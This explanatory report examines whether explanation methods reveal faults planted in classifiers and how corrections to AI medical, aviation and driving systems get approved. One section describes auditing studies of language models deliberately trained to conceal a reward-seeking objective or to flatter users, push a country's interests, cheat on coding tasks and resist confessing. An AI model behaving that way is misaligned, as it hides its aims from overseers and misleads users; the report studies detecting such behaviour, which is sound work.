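Clinical trials could also expose such faults, but few devices have been through one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

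## Experiments that plant a fault and test whether explanations reveal it

The researchers who removed shortcuts from medical classifiers knew which shortcuts to look for, but a hospital that buys a classifier does not. To test whether explanations would help such a buyer, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know about it to judge the model. Because the experimenters know what the fault is, they can tell whether a user who reports no problem has missed it. They couldn't tell with a model that became faulty by accident, because nobody has a complete list of such a model's faults.

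Idahl and colleagues set out conditions that a fault planted in a text classifier must meet. The model must have learned the fault, which experimenters can check by testing whether its accuracy is clearly lower on the original data. The fault should also look natural. In one earlier experiment, researchers inserted "text" at random into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, and a reader could spot these stray words without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted the negative reviews that contain "movie", which left every remaining sentence intact. Experimenters also often show users only cases that contain the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

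### Faulty data, faulty models and unfamiliar images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults in image classifiers and compared about 15 feature-attribution methods.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading backgrounds | Put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | They highlighted the background |
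| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | They looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Reset a trained network's layers one by one, starting nearest the output | With several methods, they hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | They often resembled those of a network trained on clothing |

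The classifier had clearly learned the backgrounds, since it sorted 97% of pictures of empty sky or bamboo into the matching class. The researchers scored the heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when its heatmaps were compared with those the background alone would produce. Most scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a stricter standard, a mask covering the whole background and none of the animal, but two variants of the SmoothGrad method scored below 0.08.

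Guided backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation were among the methods that failed to detect the damaged layers. Their heatmaps barely depend on the network's upper layers, so they cannot reveal a fault there. Resetting layers ruins the predictions, and an ordinary accuracy test would catch that damage, so this weakness matters less than it seems.

For the clothing pictures, heatmaps could look alike even when they ranked the pixels differently. With the simplest method, heatmaps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from the clothing network, but the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. A computer could have detected the difference more easily than a person looking at the heatmaps.

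The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, damaged layers or unfamiliar breeds, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the heatmap method.

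Everyone in this study saw heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the heatmaps helped people notice the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people might rely more on heatmaps in a task where they cannot recognise a wrong answer themselves.

### Shortcuts that users did not expect

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested shortcuts that users had no reason to suspect. They planted signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that signal. In a healthy model, none of the signals moved more than 10%.

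When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, these heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a heatmap marking only the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur. A heatmap can highlight the blurred background without showing that the blur itself mattered, as with the tint in the tissue images.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms when the researchers tested healthy models, which ignored the tag, on images with the tag added. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for dog photographs matched a heatmap that marks only the tag.

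| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On these photographs, a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used the tag. The gaps were larger on hand X-rays, ranging from 0.09 to 0.21.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and healthy models on these images and concluded that the methods would not have warned the user. Their figures for hand X-rays support this less clearly, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But a real user has only one model and could not make the comparison.

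The best evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. One group saw only the model's predictions. The rest also saw heatmaps, scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives their median willingness to recommend the model, from 1 to 5.

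| What people saw | Healthy model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and had concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for users who don't know what to look for. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging, because among people who had not been warned, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the healthy model's at 4. A rating of 3 means doubt rather than rejection, but that could be enough to make a company investigate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed the conclusion, arguing that some methods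 may detect unknown shortcuts.

Better explanations might not solve the problem, because many people cannot use a correct one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves on a chart. Highlights were meant to mark the part of each curve that decided the answer. The researchers wrote the AI's rule, so they could make the highlights overlap the right part by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some people did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule when asked what the AI was using.

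### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting features from sparse autoencoders. The audit also involved other techniques, including ways of questioning the model, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

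The audit shows that investigators can find a concealed objective, but not how much each tool contributed. People cannot repeat the search with a different tool once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the test as a success if any guess was right.

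| What the agent could use | Behaviours found |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all questioned the model using prompts written by a second language model. Tools that read or changed activations helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse. The experiment did not test searching the training data, so it cannot show whether that would have worked better than either approach.

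Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a large difference in one case. With chat alone, the agent found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder's features, which led it to ask about AI policy, it succeeded in eight. Two of the questioning tools did better still, succeeding in 15 attempts. In another case, features related to programming competitions were a good clue that the model cheated on coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions.

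Other researchers got better results from tools that read activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three secret-extraction tasks, the trained model did at least as well as the best questioning methods.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

How easily a tool finds a planted behaviour depends partly on how the researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They adjusted the methods so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often, but the behaviours still varied greatly in how easy they were to detect. Those mixed into a model's ordinary training, as might happen by accident, were often harder to detect than those added afterwards. A tool's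 high success rate on a planted fault may therefore be due more to how the fault was planted than to how good the tool is.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included both researchers from the hiring study, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code that picks a random number. The code had inputs named "max" and "min", and for the values 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed they ran from 2 to 9. It made this error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names had misled the model.

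Karvonen and colleagues collected more than a thousand such cases and used another model, Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. They gave Opus the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, including a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions. Across all settings, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which could easily be chance.

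They suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave something out of place in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. With the random-number code, the cause was visible in the prompt, but an investigator needed to know that the names had caused the error, and the tools' output almost never included such connections. The tools could not change activations or prompts in this test, so it did not evaluate methods that do.

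Like the concept scores, a newer method depends on the auditor suspecting the right fault before testing for it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrained 5% of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. In four of five models, this brought out the hidden behaviour about as well as retraining all the weights, but only when the examples showed that behaviour.

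### Measuring what an explanation adds

Even a correct explanation is of little use if it only repeats what the user already knows. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure an explanation by how much it improves a decision. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.

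Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have the disease. Without any information about individual patients, the best policy is to order no biopsies, which scores 0.50 on average. Now suppose that a perfect reader of the X-rays would pick out 40 patients, 26 of them ill. That reader would score (26 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.56. Doctors working without explanations choose 30 patients, 18 of them ill, and score 0.53. With explanations, 19 of the 30 patients they choose are ill, and they score 0.54. The framework then gives three values:

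Most that anyone could gain from the X-rays: 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06

Gain still available beyond the doctors' own judgement: 0.56 − 0.53 = 0.03

Gain that the explanations produced: 0.54 − 0.53 = 0.01

Researchers can use the second value before a trial to check whether there is anything left for explanations to improve. The third value requires a trial, and here it shows that the doctors got one third of the available benefit.

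Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could already work out everything in it. Such explanations help people only because people overlook things. But the proof assumes a fixed model. In a planted-fault test, the user is trying to find out which kind of model they have, and the model's activations may contain information that is missing from its inputs and outputs.

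Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the information in the heatmaps, such as people reading more carefully. In a second experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, no explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point. Researchers could have predicted this with the framework, because the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected.

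They also ran a small test modelled on the 2025 audit. A judge was given up to five sparse-autoencoder features and had to decide whether a classifier had seen toxic comments in training. The first three features contained nearly all the useful information, but even with five, the judge's accuracy improved by only 4 points. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so people might do better or worse. As in *AuditBench*, the investigator failed to use most of the available information.

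### An error nearby does not make this decision wrong

Someone refused a loan needs to know whether that decision was wrong, and finding a fault in the model may not be enough to show this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations can at best show that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's.

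Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than a 70% chance of repaying. It refuses an applicant who asks for €10,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved €11,000. If a larger loan is always harder to repay, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two amounts. The explanation cannot show which, because it would be the same in all three of these situations:

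| True chance of repaying €10,000 | True chance of repaying €11,000 | The model's mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62% | 60% | Approving €11,000 |
| 74% | 72% | Refusing €10,000 |
| 71% | 69% | Both |

In the first situation, the bank was right to refuse the applicant, even though the explanation exposed a real fault. Similarly, a skin classifier that relies on a ruler may still give the right diagnosis, since the mole beside the ruler may be a melanoma.

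Feature attributions can prove even less. If one shows that asking for more money raises the predicted chance of repayment, some of the model's estimates are probably wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. The applicant's intuition may also be mistaken. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who differ only in age look almost identical, but a bank has good reason to lend only to the 18-year-old, who is legally an adult.

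Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that give grounds for reversing a decision, none of which comes from an explanation of the model's output. A loan applicant may show that the bank used incorrect information and that the model approves the loan once the information is corrected. The person affected may have relevant evidence that the model did not use, as when a student accused of cheating produces handwritten drafts. Or equally well-supported models may reach different decisions about the same case. If 60% of such models would refuse a loan and 40% would approve it, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about that applicant.

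### Explanations as a guide to what to test

A common reply is that explanations don't need to prove anything if they help people choose what to test next. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for challenging a decision. In the loan example, the error gives the applicant a reason to ask the bank to check its estimate for €10,000.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much interpretability tools help to diagnose faults in language models. They examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian, and the tool led researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They then described each behaviour, without its cause, to two language models trained before the cases were published. In every case, both models' first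 three guesses included the right cause in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and a stranger fault might be harder to guess. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that the tools could be useful for other work, such as scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

A good suggestion is also worth more when it is expensive to test. Investigating one of Gemma's mistakes cost a dollar or two, so a researcher could afford to test a long list of guesses. The chip factory would try only two changes, so it had much more to gain from a good ranking.

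## Getting a correction approved in medicine, aviation and road transport

Once a model is part of a medical device or an aircraft, its maker may need a regulator's permission to change it, even if the change makes it safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published detailed instructions for deciding which changes to a device it must review.

### From a missed melanoma to a new submission

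Suppose an American company sells software that rates photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. A dermatologist reports that it missed a melanoma next to a sticking plaster, and the heatmap for that photograph is brightest over the plaster. The company's engineers digitally add plasters to 500 melanoma images that the software had rated suspicious, and it now rates 60 of them harmless. This confirms that a plaster can make the software miss a melanoma, as the heatmap suggested.

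The software reached the market through a 510(k), a submission in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out four questions for deciding whether a later change needs another submission. The table shows how they apply to a retrained model that no longer relies on plasters.

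| Question | Answer for the plaster repair |
| --- | --- |
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | No |
| Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? | Probably not, because the specification did not mention plasters |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm, or add a safeguard needed to prevent one? | Yes, because a missed melanoma can kill |
| Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? | Yes, because the whole model may behave differently |

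If the answer to either of the last two questions is yes, the company probably needs a new 510(k). It probably can't rely on the second question instead by arguing that the FDA cleared software that catches 90% of melanomas and that the repair only restores this. The FDA expects that a change made because a requirement was missing will usually not count as a return to the specification.

More generally, a company that changes a device to make it significantly safer, for instance to reduce a known risk, probably has to submit the change for review. Successful tests do not remove this requirement, and the company may not sell the new version until the FDA clears it. It also cannot avoid review by splitting the repair into small updates, because it has to compare each update with the version the FDA last cleared.

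Delaying a safety improvement can make sense because an attempt to remove a shortcut can do serious damage, as one of the corrections to the skin-image networks did. But patients remain exposed to the old fault during the delay. The company could warn doctors to remove plasters before they take a photograph, much as researchers advised clinics to keep surgical ink out of their images. It would have to assess the new warning under a companion guidance, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). The FDA has since replaced its quality rules for manufacturers, and advises companies to check the current ones.

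### Changes agreed in advance

A company can avoid some of this delay by asking the FDA to approve future changes together with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
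2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The company that makes the mole software might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs from the same types of camera. Its plan could require each new version to catch more melanomas, while the share of harmless moles it rates correctly falls by no more than one percentage point. The FDA recommends testing on data that the developers have not used in training, generally from several other sites. It also expects the company to compare each new version with the original and with the version just before it.

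If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission, but must document the change, update the labelling and tell users. The same applies to riskier devices that need full premarket approval rather than a 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes to these devices generally require a supplement to the approval, unless the changes follow an authorised plan and the device remains safe and effective.

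The permission is narrow. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a hospital monitor under its plan and finds that the new version can also predict when a patient will become unstable, while the old one could only detect instability after it began. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

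### Why a plan may not cover an unforeseen fault

The FDA recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. A promise to remove any shortcut found later would be unlikely to qualify. But a company may be able to fix an unforeseen fault with a method already included in the plan.

| Possible repair of the mole software | Does the yearly retraining plan cover it? |
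| --- | --- |
| Retrain on new photographs that include melanomas beside plasters | Probably, if the company follows the protocol |
| Add a training penalty for relying on plasters | Probably not, unless the protocol includes such penalties |
| Retrain as planned, but establish the correct diagnoses in a different way | No |
| Reject any photograph that contains a plaster | Probably not, because this is a new function |

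The third answer follows another FDA example, in which a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes this change, but the company has to use a different standard for the correct answers than the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.

A good repair can also lower a model's score on the agreed tests. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 harmless moles, of which 200 have a plaster beside them, but no melanomas with plasters. The old version rates every mole with a plaster as harmless, so it gets all 200 right, along with 90% of the other 800, for a total of 920. The repaired version ignores plasters and gets 90% of all 1,000 right, a total of 900.

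Old version: 200 + 720 = 920 correct, or 92%

Repaired version: 900 correct, or 90%

The repaired version fails the plan's one-point limit, although it is safer for patients with a melanoma next to a plaster. A fair test would include such patients, but the company did not know it needed them when it wrote the plan.

The company cannot simply change the test. A significant change that doesn't follow the plan probably needs a new submission. Without one, the changed device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a submission too, although the FDA intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most.

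All six of the FDA's examples use performance tests as the evidence for a change, and none uses an explanation. The heatmap helped the engineers find the fault, but it would not meet any of the criteria in such a plan.

The FDA is still working on broader guidance. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

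### Explanations for engineers, crews and investigators

European aviation rules for machine learning are at an earlier stage, but they give explanations a more definite role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists transparency and explainability among the main themes of its framework for trustworthy AI, and says the level of explanation should suit the situation and the safety risk. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA treated explanations for development and post-flight analysis separately from those that people need during operations.

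An aircraft might carry a system that finds the runway in camera images and warns the pilots if the aircraft drifts off course. The system's engineers and the authority that certifies it need to know what the model relies on and where it stops working. They can study heatmaps from thousands of landings and might discover that the model relies on a row of lights that some airports don't have.

The pilots need something much simpler, such as a message that glare is hiding the runway. The message has to arrive in time for them to act on it, and they have no time to interpret a heatmap on final approach. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its questions for applicants include how the system handles alerts, explanations and overrides, and whether the person can realistically perform their role when something goes wrong.

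To compute a heatmap for the crucial moment after an accident, investigators need the exact camera image and the version of the model that processed it. They also need to know what the pilots saw on their display, since a correct warning that appeared too late is a different fault from a wrong one. If the system didn't save this information, no explanation method can recover it.

### Showing that a changed aviation model is safe

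Engineers write detailed requirements for conventional aviation software and check that the program meets them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that existing standards such as DO-178, the main one for airborne software, are insufficient for AI because AI development starts from data rather than requirements. For example, a model learns to recognise a runway from data, so there is no written rule that an inspector could look for in its weights.

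EASA wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished model. An applicant has to show that the data are of good quality and represent the conditions the system will operate in. Tests have to show that the model performs well on new cases and withstands disturbances. The applicant must also control which version is in use, monitor its performance and connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment.

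If the engineers retrained the runway model on images from airports without the lights, they would need to repeat the tests across all the conditions for which the system is approved, not only at those airports. The new weights may also have changed how the model handles snow or a wet runway.

EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool needs formal qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone fully and independently checks that output. By the same reasoning, engineers could use an unqualified heatmap program to look for faults if they confirmed each one by experiment. If they treated a clean heatmap as proof that a fault had gone, they would first have to show that the program was reliable.

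Much of this is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper for ten weeks of consultation. EASA's September 2026 summary lists change management among the things authorities should consider, but describes no equivalent of the FDA's advance plan.

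### A recall of driverless-taxi software

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need federal approval before updating the software. When they find a safety defect, they must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and carry out a recall, which may consist only of a software update.

In February 2024 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. According to its public account, the fault appeared in two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo taxi hit the pickup, and a few minutes later another Waymo taxi hit it too. The company found that the unusual angle between the two trucks had caused its software to predict the pickup's path wrongly.

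Waymo's account mentions no heatmaps, attributions or other explanation methods. Its evidence is the two collisions and the wrong prediction behind them. The software predicts how other vehicles will move before it decides how to drive, so engineers can compare a predicted path with the real one. They have no such intermediate step to check in a mole classifier that outputs only "suspicious" or "harmless".

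Waymo began installing the repair nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January, a month before it announced the recall. This was far quicker than the mole company could manage if it needed a new 510(k), but no federal regulator reviewed the repair before Waymo deployed it.

A quick repair may also be incomplete. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software again because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. An earlier software update was supposed to solve the problem, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after it.

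### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The table summarises the duties that matter most when such a system has a fault.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
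| 14 | Maker | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, overrule it and stop it |
| 20 | Maker | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules |
| 26 | Hospital or other user | Give oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous |
| 43 | Maker | Obtain a new assessment after a substantial modification |
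| 72 | Maker | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |

None of these duties applied to medical devices yet in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, provides for a delay until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until then, makers of diagnostic AI must follow the EU's existing medical-device law, which has its own rules on monitoring and correction.

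Article 43 of the EU AI Act resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Neither approach helps with a repair that nobody specified in advance.

The duties in the table do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Under the Act, EU lawmakers must instead take its technical requirements into account when they write future rules for each industry. Article 108 sets this out for aviation, and EASA wrote its draft specifications in response. The technical requirements include human oversight, but not the duties in Articles 20, 26 and 72. Aircraft and car makers therefore have to monitor and correct their systems under their own industries' safety laws.

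### How many tests it takes to prove a low failure rate

Rare failures make it hard to prove that a repair worked. Suppose the repaired runway system fails on a share p of landings. If the landings are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

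When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 landings, its maker would need:

n = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 landings without a failure

If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the maker needs roughly 470,000 landings with no second failure. If the engineers repair the fault behind that failure, they have a new model. They can't simply count the old model's successful landings towards the total, so they may have to start the count again.

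No feasible amount of testing can show that the most serious failures are rare enough. EASA's existing guidance for large aeroplanes expects a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours, or more than 300 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Applying the formula to all cases together can also hide a fault that affects only a few of them. If one landing in 100 takes place at an airport without the row of lights, 300,000 landings include only 3,000 at such airports. If there are no failures among those 3,000, the upper bound for such airports is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the overall bound.

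The assumption of independent trials is also a problem, because a thousand camera frames from one landing share the same weather and runway. The FDA says that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot determine how likely they are. The mole software gives the same wrong answer every time it is given the same photograph. Its failure rate therefore depends on the mix of photographs in the test, and may be quite different in a clinic that uses more plasters. If a company cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA advises judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

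A correct explanation can make testing more efficient. If it identifies the missing lights as the cause, the engineers can run 3,000 extra approaches at airports without them instead of waiting for 300,000 ordinary landings. These approaches would show whether the repair had reduced that fault to below 1 in 1,000 approaches without the lights, but they would reveal little about other faults.

### Late outcomes, little time and few experts

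To count failures, someone has to know when the system was wrong. When the mole software flags a mole as suspicious, the doctor can order a biopsy, and the company may learn of a false alarm within weeks. If the software classifies the mole as harmless, there is usually no biopsy, and a missed melanoma may be diagnosed a year later at another hospital, where the doctors may not know that the software assessed the mole.

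Monitoring will therefore tend to find false alarms sooner than missed cancers. A company that retrains on the early results might make the software less cautious when it should be more cautious. The FDA suggests that companies explain how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the definition of an adverse event. For the mole software, this could mean following a random sample of patients with supposedly harmless moles for several years. Outcome records can also measure the wrong thing, as they did for the hand-edited sepsis model.

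Explanations help less when people have to act immediately. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second, and no one in a driverless taxi is monitoring explanations of its decisions. Explanations can still help engineers before release or investigators afterwards, but correcting a decision as it happens requires an automatic safeguard or a person who can take control in time.

A shortage of experts also slows approval. Someone who judges the plaster repair needs to understand skin cancer, image classifiers and medical-device law, and few people know all three. EASA suggests that aviation authorities form groups that cover safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. Smaller authorities may struggle to find these people, particularly when companies want to hire them too.

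Research has done little to reduce this work. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* found that research has focused much less on audits before release than on models already in use, and that little of it turns explanations into something a company can use to comply with regulations. Inspectors have no agreed standard for deciding whether a set of heatmaps is good enough.

### Corrections that cause new errors

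The FDA warns that changes to software can have unintended effects, especially when a program has no clear boundaries between its parts. A neural network is an extreme case because most of its weights affect many different decisions. Retraining it to ignore plasters may also change its answers for photographs without them.

An unchanged average can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions of the mole software each miss 50 of 1,000 melanomas. They may miss the same 50, or the new version may catch 30 that the old one missed and miss 30 that the old one caught. The company can find out by running both versions on the same images and having a dermatologist examine every case where they disagree. If the 30 new misses are mostly on dark skin, the repair has shifted harm to patients with dark skin.

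Even this comparison covers only the images the company has, and the software can make new errors on new cases, as happened in Amsterdam's pilot. A cautious company could first run the repaired software in several clinics, recording its answers without showing them to doctors, and compare both versions on the same new patients.

The FDA also asks whether a company has criteria for returning to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. Returning to the earlier version of the mole software would bring back the plaster fault. The company would have to decide which version is likely to harm fewer patients, and warn doctors about its remaining faults.
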